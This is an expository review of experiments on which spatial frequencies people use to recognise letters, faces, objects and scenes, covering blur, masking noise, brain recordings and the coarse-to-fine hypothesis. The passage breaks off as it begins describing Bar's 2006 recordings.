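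Blur has other effects that a score of 80 per cent doesn't reflect. In *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time*, people inspected letters and faces through a window that followed their gaze, and they needed a wider window and more time when the images were blurred. The windows were 1.2 to 9 degrees wide and the target was 4 degrees, so the narrowest ones revealed only a small part at a time. Reading, however, seems to need little more detail than recognising single letters does. In *Spatial frequency requirements for reading revisited* (Kwon and Legge, 2012), people read blurred words that appeared one after another in the same place, and the cutoff for reading speed was very similar to the one for recognising letters.

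Other researchers had put the most useful frequencies at 2 to 3 cycles per letter and 8 to 16 cycles per face, well above these cutoffs. Kwon and Legge think the two sets of numbers probably measure different things. Their cutoffs are the lowest at which people can still recognize letters and faces, while the higher figures describe the band that people use best.

### Thumbnails

Shrinking a picture is another way to remove its high frequencies. A picture 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles per image.

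Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, gave six people unlimited time to sort 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchen, street and forest. The photographs were 8, 16, 32, 64 or 256 pixels on a side. The researchers enlarged them smoothly, because turning each pixel into a visible square adds sharp edges that hinder recognition. Accuracy at 32 pixels was only 7 per cent lower than at 256, although the smaller picture has one sixty-fourth of the pixels, and it dropped quickly below 32. Another six people sorted grey versions and needed about 64 pixels, or up to 32 cycles per image. Colour can evidently make up for some missing detail, which matters when comparing these results with experiments on grey pictures.

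People can recognise scenes in 32-pixel thumbnails, which contain none of the octave above 28 cycles per image, so they can recognise scenes without that octave. *How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) reports that people could also name four or five of the objects in 32-pixel colour scenes with 80 per cent accuracy. In another test by Torralba and colleagues, four people judged whether photographs reduced to 32 pixels on the shorter side contained a car. They missed about 10 per cent of the cars, but still did better than the best computer programs of the time did with the full-size pictures.

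Much of this ability depends on context. When Torralba and colleagues cut out the smallest objects that people had named correctly in the scenes, the objects were unrecognisable on their own. A few grey pixels on a desk are probably a monitor, but on a blank background they could be many things. People in these experiments were partly recognising the room and inferring what was likely to be in it, which is a legitimate way to recognise objects but differs from seeing their shapes.

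How much accuracy counts as success also matters. According to *How low can you go?*, people could tell categories of paintings, birds and faces apart at well above chance from pictures of 2 by 2 pixels, and could recognise individual images above chance from a single pixel. A single pixel holds only the picture's average brightness or colour and has no spatial frequencies, so above-chance performance is a weak test of what low frequencies contribute to seeing an object.

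People may identify blurred pictures correctly without knowing it. *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images* describes an experiment in which five people saw pairs of extremely blurred pictures and said which of the two contained an animal. They were right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They said they were purely guessing in 60 per cent of trials, but were still right in 68 per cent of those. They were certain in only 9 per cent of trials, and 96 per cent of those answers were correct. The low frequencies left in the pictures were enough to beat chance, but seldom enough for ordinary, confident recognition.

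### Broad and narrow categories

Whether low frequencies suffice depends on how fine a distinction the person has to make. Psychologists call a broad category such as "animal" superordinate, an everyday one such as "dog" basic, and a narrow one such as "collie" subordinate. Collin and McMullen tested all three levels in 2005 with pictures of animals and vehicles. *Stimulus Type, Level of Categorization, and Spatial-Frequencies Utilization* (Harel and Bentin, 2009) reports that filtering had almost no effect in their study when people checked whether a picture belonged to a superordinate or basic category. When people checked for a subordinate category, they were slower and less accurate with low-pass pictures than with unfiltered or high-pass ones.

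Harel and Bentin wanted to know whether faces follow the same pattern. Their 22 participants read a category name, saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, and pressed a button to say whether the two matched. The low-pass pictures kept frequencies below about 10 cycles per image, and the high-pass pictures kept those above about 65. For the basic level, the names were "face", "car" and "airplane". For the subordinate level, people distinguished Chinese from Israeli faces, airliners from combat jets, and European from Japanese cars. (Nobody could do the cars, even unfiltered, so Harel and Bentin dropped them from the analysis.)

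Planes and faces gave opposite results. At the subordinate level, removing the high frequencies delayed answers about planes by around 80 milliseconds, and removing the low ones delayed them by around 20. For faces, the corresponding delays were about 17 and 87 milliseconds. Among planes, blurring mostly affected airliners. Harel and Bentin suggest that this is because the blur erases the row of small windows along an airliner's side, which combat jets lack. So even the claim that fine distinctions need high frequencies is only a rule of thumb, because it depends on which frequencies carry the distinguishing feature.

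Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, used much shorter exposures. They split the pictures into three frequency bands, with boundaries at about 2 and 5 cycles per degree. Each picture appeared for 12.5 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length and then a patch of noise. The broad task was to tell a car from an animal, the intermediate task a bird from a cat or dog, and the fine task a duck from a pigeon.

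For the broad task, accuracy was very high in every band, and accuracy with the lowest band was not significantly lower than with the full picture. In the other two tasks, accuracy was low with the lowest band and rose as the band moved up. With the highest band, people did almost as well on ducks and pigeons as on animals and cars. Since near-perfect scores might have hidden differences in the broad task, Ashtiani and colleagues repeated all the tasks with noise added to the pictures, which lowered accuracy overall but left the pattern unchanged. Two computer models of object recognition showed the same pattern on the same categories. This suggests that the low band doesn't contain enough information for any person or model to tell a duck from a pigeon.

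The experiments disagree about the middle, or basic, level. Collin and McMullen found that blur hardly affected it, while Ashtiani and colleagues found a clear loss of accuracy. The short exposure may be one reason. Another is that the basic level is a matter of language, and some pairs of basic categories look much more alike than others. It is easier to mistake a blurred bird for a blurred cat than a blurred plane for a face. Kwon and Legge's results with letters and faces fit this explanation. The similarity between the alternatives probably predicts the necessary cutoff better than the level of the category does.

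### Sampling the whole spectrum at random

Most of these comparisons between "low" and "high" frequencies leave out a wide band in the middle, and moving the cutoffs would only change which frequencies are missing. Harel and Bentin's pictures, for example, contained frequencies either below 10 cycles per image or above 65, so neither set included much of the two and a half octaves between, where the most useful frequencies might be.

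Caplette and colleagues avoided cutoffs altogether by sampling frequencies at random, a method with the name of SF Bubbles. It works like this:

1. For each trial, choose 20 points at random along the range from 0.5 to 128 cycles per image.
2. Spread each point into a smooth bump, and make a filter that passes the frequencies under the bumps and weakens the rest.
3. Show the filtered picture for 300 milliseconds, then a name, and record how quickly and how accurately the person says whether they match.
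4. After many trials, use regression to find which frequencies tended to be present when the person answered quickly.

In an experiment by Caplette and colleagues, 47 people each did 1,000 trials with 72 grey pictures of objects. The researchers first gave all the pictures the same power spectrum, so that no object could stand out just by having more contrast in some frequency band. They also adjusted the response times for each object separately, because some names take longer to read than others.

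Fast correct answers were associated with frequencies between 14 and 24 cycles per object, or 2.3 to 4 cycles per degree. (The objects nearly filled the pictures, so the figures in cycles per image are about the same.) This band is less than an octave wide, and many earlier experimenters would have filtered out most of it. A low-pass filter with a sharp cutoff at 14 cycles per image would remove all of it but still leave more than half the energy of a typical photograph.

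This is the best evidence from filtering that people favour a middle band, but the effect was on speed. Accuracy averaged 87 per cent and did not correlate significantly with the presence of any frequency. The most likely explanation is that a random selection of frequencies nearly always includes enough to identify the object, and that people take slightly longer when the middle ones are missing. The useful frequencies also varied somewhat depending on whether people associated the object with an emotion and with a particular setting. The pictures had low contrast, which makes the experiment less like looking at an ordinary photograph. The result is an average over one set of objects and one task, so it would be unwise to treat 14 and 24 as fixed limits.

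### High-pass pictures and line drawings

People are good at recognising blurred pictures, and also pictures with only the fine detail left. At the basic level, Harel and Bentin's participants were about 94 per cent accurate, with no significant difference between unfiltered, low-pass and high-pass pictures. The filters slowed them down somewhat. Planes took equally long with either filter, but faces took longer only when the low frequencies were removed. Caplette and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Calderone and colleagues on broad categories, in which people were equally fast and accurate with low-pass and high-pass pictures.

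Familiar objects might be a special case, because people could guess them from a few remembered details. *Categorical and coordinate processing in object recognition depends on different spatial frequencies* (Saneyoshi and Michimata, 2014) used objects that nobody had seen before, made of cubes, cylinders, cones and spheres. People studied an unfiltered object, then saw a second one from a slightly different angle and said whether it was the same. They made errors in about 5 per cent of trials. Responses took an average of 606 milliseconds for high-pass pictures, 608 for low-pass ones and 589 for unfiltered ones.

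Low-pass pictures slowed people down when a part had moved from one block to another, and high-pass pictures slowed them down when it had moved to a different place on the same block. The similarity of the averages is less impressive than it looks. Saneyoshi and Michimata give the widths of their filters as 24 cycles per degree for the low-pass one and 8 for the high-pass one, so at face value both let through much of the range between 8 and 24. They also left out two participants who couldn't make out the high-pass pictures at all.

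Line drawings are the most familiar case of recognition without shading, texture or colour. In 1988 Biederman and Ju found that people identified objects in simple line drawings about as quickly and accurately as in colour photographs. Line drawings contain low frequencies as well as high ones, because a thin dark line on white paper darkens its surroundings on average, so this result is weaker evidence that high frequencies are enough than researchers often assume. Kihara and colleagues' edge drawing of an ImageNet picture had most of its energy at low frequencies. A line drawing is still visible after a moderate blur, whereas in a high-pass picture each edge becomes a light line next to a dark one, and blurring makes the two cancel to an even grey. Line drawings show that people can do without most of a photograph's surface detail, but high-pass photographs are a better test of whether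 they can do without low frequencies.

High-pass photographs also show that overall shape can be visible without low spatial frequencies. The outline of a plane is coarse in the sense that it extends across the whole picture, but a high-pass picture still shows it as thin lines, which have high spatial frequencies. Evidence that people recognise things by their overall shape therefore doesn't show that they use low frequencies. Shao and colleagues describe the argument that coarse structure is more stable than fine texture. This is a good reason to rely on shape, but not on low frequencies in particular, because high frequencies also convey shape.

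For most broad and everyday categories, low frequencies are sufficient but not necessary for recognition. The claim that people depend on low frequencies fits face recognition best and telling ducks from pigeons worst. To find out which frequencies people use when all of them are available, an experimenter has to keep every frequency in the picture and disturb one band at a time, usually with noise.

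Filtering experiments lend little support to the idea that a neural network should copy people's reliance on low frequencies, but they do show whether a blurred picture still contains enough information to recognise the object. It usually contains enough to tell animals from cars, at least for a human viewer, but the blur may remove the detail that a network needs to tell one bird from another.

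## Experiments that add noise to pictures

Critical-band masking, a method from research on hearing, adds noise to one frequency band of an otherwise intact picture. Experiments with this method show that people depend on a band only one or two octaves wide to recognize what they see. For photographs of objects, this band lies in the middle of the frequency range, and noise at the lowest frequencies has little effect on recognition.

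### From tones to letters

Around 1940 the physicist Harvey Fletcher asked people to detect a pure tone in a narrow band of noise centred on the tone's frequency. As he gradually widened the band, the tone became harder to hear, but beyond a certain width the added noise made no difference. *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing* (Carlyon, 1995) describes the model that grew out of this experiment, in which a listener detects the tone through an auditory filter centred on its frequency, and only noise that passes through the filter can mask the tone.

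Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, applied the same reasoning to sight. Suppose that a person identifies letters through a channel that passes a share G(f) of whatever noise is present at spatial frequency f. If N(f) is the power of the noise, then

E − E₀ = k · Σ G(f) · N(f)

where E is the energy (squared contrast added up over the letter) that the person needs to identify the letter, E₀ is the energy they need without noise, and k is a constant. Noise in a single band leaves only one term in the sum, so the extra energy that the letter needs is a direct measure of G in that band.

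Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*, used the method in a typical form:

1. Take a lowercase letter one degree high and add noise one octave wide, centred on one of eight frequencies from 1 to 14 cycles per degree.
2. Show it for 200 milliseconds and ask which letter it was.
3. Adjust the letter's contrast from trial to trial to find the level at which the person is right 64 per cent of the time.
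4. Do the same for every band, and once with no noise.
5. Convert the contrasts to energies, subtract the energy for the letter without noise, divide by the noise power at each frequency, and fit a bell curve to the results on a logarithmic frequency axis.

The top of the curve is the channel's centre frequency. For the three people they tested it averaged 3.6 cycles per letter.

Some experimenters use low-pass noise instead and raise its cutoff in steps. Each step adds more noise, so the threshold rises fastest as the cutoff passes through the frequencies the person uses. Both versions assume that the effects of noise in different bands add up. Earlier researchers tested this by adding two separate bands of noise at once and found that the effects were close to additive.

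Solomon and Pelli found that people identify letters through the same kind of filter that they use to detect a grating, centred on about 3 cycles per letter and one to two octaves wide. This is unsurprising for a grating, which has all its contrast at one frequency, but a letter has contrast across the whole range. Oruc and Landy note in *Letter identification* that every band contains information that helps to tell letters apart. Low-frequency noise would have most impaired a program that made the best use of all this information, but people were insensitive to such noise. Solomon and Pelli took this to be a limit of human vision.

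### Channel frequency and letter size

If people used the same features of a letter at every size, the channel would stay at a fixed number of cycles per letter at any viewing distance. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, trace this view to Parish and Sperling and to Solomon and Pelli. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997) reports an experiment that was expected to confirm this view. It measured channels for three Roman fonts and for Chinese characters, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees. As the letters shrank, the channel's frequency in cycles per degree grew more slowly than this view predicts.

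Najib Majaj and colleagues published the full account in 2002. The relevant property of an alphabet is its stroke frequency: the average number of lines that a horizontal slice through a letter crosses, divided by the letter's width. The channel frequency follows from it:

f_channel / 10 = (f_stroke / 10)^(2/3)

with f_channel in cycles per degree and f_stroke in strokes per degree. Young and Smithson's letters had 1.57 strokes per degree. Dividing by 10 gives 0.157, raising that to the power 2/3 gives 0.291, and multiplying by 10 gives 2.91 cycles per degree. The letters were one degree high, so the prediction is also 2.91 cycles per letter. The 3.6 they measured is about a third of an octave higher.

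Letters twice as large, at two degrees, would have 0.785 strokes per degree, and the formula would give 1.83 cycles per degree, or 3.67 cycles per letter. Each doubling of size raises the channel's frequency in cycles per letter by 26 per cent (a factor of the cube root of 2), and from 0.07 to 10 degrees it increases about fivefold. People identify large letters more by their edges and small ones more by their coarse form.

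### Photographs in noise

Letters consist of a few similar strokes, so a narrow channel might be enough for them. Photographs contain large and small objects, with and without texture, so one would expect people to need a wider band. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 14 people recruited online.

The researchers took 1,100 photographs from ImageNet in 16 everyday categories, such as dog, truck, oven and chair. They made the pictures grey, because noise is hard to define for colour, and cut the contrast to 20 per cent so that strong noise wouldn't push pixels past black or white. They left some pictures without noise and added noise to the rest in one of seven octave-wide spatial-frequency bands, with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each viewer had unlimited time to choose a category by clicking one of 16 buttons. The first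 50 trials were practice with feedback, and the other 1,050 had no feedback.

Subramanian and colleagues kept the picture's contrast constant and varied the noise, the reverse of the letter experiments. For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent (guessing would give about 6 per cent). If weak noise in a band is enough to lower accuracy this much, people depend on that band.

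If a photograph's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25, the faded version has 0.05, so the strongest noise had about three times the faded picture's contrast. The noise had the same total power in every band. This is sensible because a picture with a 1/f² spectrum also has equal energy in every octave, so the ratio of picture to noise is the same in each. ImageNet's spectrum is probably somewhat steeper. With the exponent of 2.46 that Kihara and colleagues reported, the octave around 3.5 cycles per image has 2.6 times the energy of the octave around 28. This might explain a little of people's resistance to low-frequency noise, but it makes their resistance to high-frequency noise more surprising, since the picture is weakest there.

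The channel was 1.00 octave wide, no wider than the channel for letters. Noise at frequencies well below or well above it did little to impair recognition. Subramanian and colleagues included a grid of noisy pictures to show readers where the channel lies. Each column has noise in a different frequency band, with the noise growing stronger down the page, and readers are invited to find the point in each column where the object disappears. They put the typical peak of sensitivity at 28 to 56 cycles per image. The neural networks they tested had channels two to four times as wide as people's.

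Only fourteen people took part, but their results were very similar. A bigger limitation is that the measurements were coarse. The noise bands were an octave wide and an octave apart, and the noise doubled from one level to the next, which is too coarse to justify the two decimal places in 1.00. Subramanian and colleagues call this the same channel that people use for letters, but they can only mean that it has about the same width, because its position changes with the size and kind of object.

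### The channel in the brain

Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, showed noisy pictures of the same kind to ten people while scanning their brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. The ventral stream is a series of areas that the brain uses to recognise things. It runs from V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, through V2, V3 and V4 to the ventral temporal cortex on the underside of the brain.

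The pictures were ten photographs, one from each of ten categories, with noise added in the same seven bands and at the same strengths as before. Each appeared for three seconds. The participants watched a dot in the middle of the screen and pressed a button when it changed colour; they didn't have to recognise anything.

On some trials, participants saw noise with no photograph, which showed how strongly each brain area responded to each frequency band. V1 responded to a range about two octaves wide. The range widened in successive areas, to about five octaves in the ventral temporal cortex, and shifted towards low frequencies.

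The researchers then tested how noise affected how well a simple program could identify the photograph from brain activity. The program averaged the activity patterns recorded for each photograph without noise. It then matched the pattern from each noisy trial to the photograph whose average pattern correlated with it best. For each frequency band, the researchers estimated how much noise would halve the program's accuracy. In every brain area, the frequencies that reduced accuracy covered about two octaves, centred on about 19 cycles per image. The amount of noise needed to halve accuracy rose eightfold from V1 to the ventral temporal cortex, where it approached the amount people can tolerate when naming objects.

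Later areas also responded much less to noise, relative to photographs, than V1 did. To produce as strong a response as a photograph, noise needed 256 times as much power in the ventral temporal cortex as in V1. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that V1 sets the width of the channel and that later areas remove noise from the signal without narrowing the channel further.

The second half of this claim is better supported than the first. If the ventral temporal cortex responds to noise across five octaves, frequencies outside V1's two-octave range must be reaching it, so V1 may favour that range without blocking other frequencies. The program also had an easier task than a person, since it only had to tell ten particular photographs apart and could have used differences that have nothing to do with recognising a dog or a boat. Still, the narrow band appeared while participants were attending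 to a coloured dot, so it probably doesn't depend on deliberately trying to recognise the picture.

### Where the peak lies

The 2026 paper gives the human channel as 1.5 octaves wide and centred close to the brain areas' 19 cycles per image. These figures and the 2023 ones come from the same data on 14 people, analysed differently.

In 2023 the researchers reduced each band's threshold to a whole number from 0 to 4, fitted a bell curve to the seven numbers, and measured the curve's width at half its height. In 2026 they fitted a model of the chance of a correct answer at every combination of frequency and noise strength. They defined the width as the range of frequencies over which the noise power needed to halve accuracy is at most twice its minimum. Because the two studies defined width differently, the difference between 1.0 and 1.5 octaves is not evidence that the people or pictures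 differed.

The peak in the printed demonstration also moved. In the 2026 version of the grid it is typically near 14 cycles per image, one to two octaves below the 28 to 56 of the earlier version. The new caption specifies a viewing distance of twice the grid's width, at which each picture spans about 4 degrees, while the old caption gives no distance. But distance can't explain much of the gap. If photographs follow the same law as letters, the peak in cycles per image rises only with the cube root of the picture's size on the eye. The pictures would have to appear eight times larger to move the peak from 14 to 28, and 64 times larger to move it to 56. Both grids are informal demonstrations, so the fitted value of around 19 deserves more weight than either.

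In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether photographs follow the law. Seven people sorted 1,050 ImageNet pictures into the 16 categories. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds in a square window 3, 6 or 12 degrees wide. The channel was again about 1.5 octaves wide, and its centre followed the two-thirds rule. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a conference abstract that gives no centre frequencies. Over this fourfold range of sizes, the rule also predicts a shift of only two thirds of an octave in cycles per image, which is less than the spacing between the noise bands. The abstract lists the bands as running from 0.2 to 14 cycles per image, but 0.2 cycles across a picture is hardly a pattern, so the unit may actually be cycles per degree.

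If the rule holds, the second demonstration agrees well with the brain recordings. The pictures in the scanner spanned about 10.6 degrees (assuming that one image pixel took up one screen pixel), compared with 4.1 in the demonstration. The rule therefore predicts a peak for the scanner pictures at 14 × (10.6/4.1)^(1/3), or 19 cycles per image. Because the bands were an octave apart, some of this agreement must be luck.

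Comparisons with letters are also complicated by how each study measured noise. Young and Smithson divided their thresholds by the noise power per grating, while the 2023 and 2026 analyses of photographs used the total power in the band. Each octave contains four times as many gratings as the one below it, so the same total power gives each grating a quarter as much. Dividing by the power per grating therefore raises the high-frequency end of the curve. For a bell-shaped channel 1.5 octaves wide, this moves the peak up by a little over half an octave, with no change in what people see.

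### Switching channels

Majaj and colleagues found that people kept using the same channel to identify a letter even when noise covered that channel's band and another band would have worked better. They concluded that the letter determines the channel and that the viewer cannot choose it.

Oruc and Landy disagreed with Majaj and colleagues. In their main experiment on this question, people saw one of five letters for 150 milliseconds in masking noise at four strengths. When the noise was strong enough, people switched to frequencies where the letter stood out better. Oruc and Landy think Majaj and colleagues missed this because their noise was too weak.

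Oruc and Landy replicated the effect of letter size with letters of three sizes and looked for its cause. The obvious candidate was the contrast sensitivity function, since people may favour whichever part of the letter falls at frequencies they see well. A computer program with human contrast sensitivity showed the same dependence on size. Adding white noise made all frequencies about equally hard to see, which removed the program's dependence on size but not people's. Oruc and Landy suggest that people have adapted to their own contrast sensitivity over the long term and don't change their habits for one experiment.

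So the channel is probably a strong preference that people can overcome when they have to. If the preference were weak, noise in one band would hardly matter, because people could switch to the clean frequencies on either side, which usually hold enough information to name the object. In the online experiment people had as long as they liked to do so, and noise in the middle band still reduced their accuracy to 50 per cent.

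### Missing frequencies and noisy frequencies

Masking experiments show that people identify letters using a channel at about 3 cycles per letter. This is well above the filtering cutoff of 0.9 because people can identify letters from lower frequencies than the ones they use when they have a choice.

Filtering can also find the preferred band, if the experimenter looks for the cutoff at which low-pass and high-pass images are equally hard to identify. That cutoff marks the middle of the useful band. In *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014) tested the same three people, all co-authors, with both filtering and noise. They measured how much contrast each person needed to identify low-pass and high-pass letters at a series of cutoffs, then repeated the procedure with unfiltered letters in low-pass and high-pass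 noise.

| Letter height | Centre with filtered letters | Centre with filtered noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 degrees | 2.0 cycles per letter | 2.3 cycles per letter |
| 1.3 degrees | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2.6 degrees | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 5.3 degrees | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The two methods agree to within about a third of an octave at every size. Both give a steeper increase with size than the two-thirds law, which predicts a doubling from the top row to the bottom. But their estimates of the band's width differ, averaging 0.7 octaves with filtered letters and 2.0 with filtered noise. Hall and colleagues suggest that people partly avoided the noise by shifting to less noisy frequencies, which would make the band look wider than it is.

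People can recognise a blurred picture from its low frequencies, but they don't fall back on those frequencies when noise covers the middle ones, probably because the visual system chooses a channel according to where it finds contrast. A blurred picture has no contrast in the middle band, so the channel moves down. Majaj and colleagues found that filtering letters moved the channel in the same direction as the filter, though not as far. Young and Smithson found that simulated optical blur also moved the channel, which was centred on 2.3 cycles per letter for an out-of-focus letter and 3.6 for a sharp one. The loss of image quality alone didn't account for this shift, and people couldn't have prepared for the blur because its type changed from trial to trial. Noise fills the middle band with useless contrast, and the channel tends to stay there.

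Contrast may also partly explain why masking and filtering give different results in people. Kwon and Legge found that people need higher contrast to recognise blurred letters. Most filtering experiments use fairly strong contrast, but the photographs in the masking experiment had only a fifth of their normal contrast. Low frequencies may therefore be enough for recognition in an ordinary blurred photograph but not in a low-contrast one. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledged the difference between masking and filtering results in 2023 and left the matter for later work.

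Adding noise can also change which frequencies people use. When Hall and colleagues put their largest filtered letters in white noise, the centre of the useful band rose from 6.0 to 10.5 cycles per letter, probably because the noise hid the letters' low frequencies especially well. Experiments that add noise could therefore exaggerate how much people neglect low frequencies, at least for large letters.

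The random-sampling experiment by Caplette and colleagues avoids this problem because it used no noise. It found a range of 14 to 24 cycles per image, and the revised centre of 19 falls in the middle of that range. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is the best reason to believe that people use a middle band of spatial frequencies to recognise objects.

The revision matters to anyone blurring a network's input to imitate human vision. A channel 1.5 octaves wide and centred on 19 cycles per image spans about 11 to 32. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 28 would keep most of it but remove nearly all of a channel that runs from 28 to 56. A cutoff of 14 would remove most of the channel on either estimate.

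## Timing experiments and brain recordings

Even if people recognise most things from a middle band of frequencies, the brain might still analyse low frequencies first. According to this coarse-to-fine hypothesis, vision starts with a blurred version of the picture and uses it to guide the analysis of the detail. The masking experiment with photographs can't rule this out, because its viewers had unlimited time, and analysing low frequencies a few hundredths of a second earlier would hardly have affected their answers. Experiments with very short exposures and recordings of brain activity support the hypothesis fairly well for scenes and objects. But the order can change with the task and the kind of picture, and it seems to be reversed for printed words.

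### Hybrid images

A hybrid image combines the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva used hybrids in 1994 for *From Blobs to Boundary Edges*. One hybrid combines the blurred masses of a city with the sharp lines of a highway. People see the highway when they look at the image normally, but they see the city when they squint or step back, because the highway's lines are then too fine to make out. The scene a viewer reports therefore shows which frequencies they used. An ordinary photograph can't show this, because all its frequencies belong to the same scene.

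In the first experiment, people saw a hybrid for either 30 or 150 milliseconds, then an ordinary picture, and said whether the two matched. According to the summary in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?* (Oliva and Schyns, 1997), people tended to match the hybrid to its low-frequency scene after 30 milliseconds and to its high-frequency scene after 150. The second experiment used two hybrids in quick succession. One scene went from low frequencies in the first hybrid to high frequencies in the second, while another did the reverse, and people mostly named the coarse-to-fine scene.

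These results show which frequencies people use first, but not that low frequencies matter more overall. The high-frequency scene already dominated at 150 milliseconds, which is less than the 200 to 300 milliseconds that people usually keep their eyes on one spot. People could also match the high-frequency half of a hybrid when it appeared alone for 30 milliseconds, so fine detail was available even then, and the low-frequency scene dominated only when the two were shown together. It may have dominated because low frequencies usually have more contrast.

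The hybrids also lacked many of the frequencies that people seem to use most. The usual cutoffs were 2 and 6 cycles per degree, or 13 and 38 cycles per image in the 1997 pictures, which were about 6.4 degrees wide. The gap between these cutoffs covers most of the channel of 11 to 32 cycles from the masking experiments.

### The effect of the task

If the visual system had to begin with the coarse scale, a viewer's recent experience shouldn't change which scene they see in a hybrid. Oliva and Schyns tested this in 1997, first checking whether both scales were available early. Fifteen people saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds, then a mask, then an ordinary picture of a scene, which they named aloud. They were faster if the hybrid had contained that scene, by 25 milliseconds if it had been in the low frequencies and by 47 if it had been in the high ones. These two gains did not differ significantly.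 The brief hybrid had thus prepared people to name either of its scenes.

Another 24 people began with six pictures in which one scale held a scene and the other held only noise. The scene was always in the low frequencies for half the people and always in the high frequencies for the rest. They then saw twelve hybrids, with a different scene at each scale, without being told of the change. Each hybrid was a 135-millisecond animation in which the two cutoffs converged on 4 cycles per degree, so that no frequencies were missing by the end. The people who had practised on low frequencies named the low-frequency scene 73 per cent of the time, and the others named the high-frequency scene 72 per cent of the time. Afterwards, 23 of the 24 said they had noticed only one scene in each picture. Several said it had looked noisy, as if seen through a dirty window.

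In a further experiment, people named the low-frequency scene in a hybrid without noticing the high-frequency one. They were then 29 milliseconds faster with the next picture if it showed the scene they had missed. Both scales evidently enter the visual system early, and practice with six pictures can determine which one a person becomes aware of. Coarse-to-fine processing therefore can't be compulsory, though it may still be the default.

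This flexibility may arise fairly late in processing. Craddock, Martinovic and Müller (2013), in *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 German speakers. Before each filtered picture, a word told them either to judge whether the object was living or to give the grammatical gender of its name, which requires identifying the object more specifically. In roughly the first fifth of a second, high-frequency pictures produced larger responses than low-frequency ones, but the task did not affect these early responses. However, the experiment is a weaker test of flexibility than the hybrids were, because each picture contained only one frequency band and viewers could not choose between scales.

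### Other evidence for coarse-to-fine processing

Some of the older evidence came from David Navon's experiments in the 1970s with large letters made up of small ones. A conflicting large letter slowed people down when they were reading the small ones, but conflicting small letters didn't slow them down when they were reading the large one. Many researchers took this as a sign that people process low frequencies first. But high frequencies can convey overall shape too, as high-pass photographs show. Oliva and Schyns also show this with a hybrid image in which people can read a large C in the low frequencies, a large F in the high ones, and the small Ls that make up both.

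Bertrand Pilon and Arguin (2024) review two more direct methods in *The processing of spatial frequencies through time in visual word recognition*. In the first, experimenters show a scene as a short sequence of filtered versions. People categorise it faster when the sequence runs from low to high frequencies than when it runs from high to low. In the second, experimenters vary the frequencies at random during the exposure and work out which ones helped at each moment. Caplette, Wicker and Gosselin used this method and found that frequencies below 20 cycles per image were the most useful for recognising objects, and that higher ones became more useful over time. The range below 20 cycles per image includes roughly the lower half of the masking channel, so the result fits a preference for middle frequencies and the coarse-to-fine hypothesis equally well.

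Bertrand Pilon and Arguin's main concern is that all these pictures might trigger processes that normal vision doesn't use, because people outside a laboratory don't see objects with two identities or objects whose sharpness changes from moment to moment. Bertrand Pilon and Arguin know of no evidence that this has distorted the results.

The order may also differ between the brain's two hemispheres. *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception* (Kauffmann, Ramanoël and Peyrin, 2014) reviews evidence that the right hemisphere is more involved with low frequencies and the left with high ones. For example, a woman with damage to the right side of her visual cortex had more trouble recognising low-frequency scenes than high-frequency ones. In one brain-scanning study of short sequences, the right side of the visual cortex appeared to work from coarse to fine and the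 corresponding regions on the left from fine to coarse.

### Bar's model

The neuroscientist Moshe Bar proposed in 2003 that the brain uses the early, blurred version of a picture to guess what the object is. Tal and Bar (2014), in *The proactive brain and the fate of dead hypotheses*, describe the model with the example of a hairdryer:

1. Two main kinds of nerve fibre carry signals from the eye. Magnocellular fibres are fast and respond best to coarse patterns, while parvocellular fibres are slower and carry colour and fine detail.
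2. The magnocellular signals deliver a blurred hairdryer to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye sockets.
3. The orbitofrontal cortex activates the familiar objects with a similar outline, perhaps a drill, a gun, a boomerang and a hairdryer.
4. It passes this shortlist back to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream.
5. Meanwhile the detail has been travelling up the ventral stream. It arrives at the temporal cortex and settles which candidate is right.

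This helps the temporal cortex, which has to compare the detail with only a few objects. Tal and Bar suggest that the brain then actively suppresses the rejected candidates, so that one of them, such as a drill, would briefly be harder than usual to recognise. They acknowledge that there is no compelling evidence for this yet.

A first guess from a blurred picture can also mislead. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* points out that if someone mistakes the background for the object, or groups the object's parts wrongly, every candidate that follows from the mistake is wrong too.

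In the model, low frequencies only narrow the search, and high frequencies are necessary for the final choice. Bar and his colleagues expect that people whose frontal route doesn't work would still recognise objects, but more slowly. The model therefore doesn't imply that people recognise objects mainly from low frequencies.

### The 2006 recordings

Bar's group published the main test of the model in 2006. They used magnetoencephalography, which detects the weak magnetic fields of active nerve cells and can time them to the millisecond. They also used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which is much slower but locates activity more precisely.

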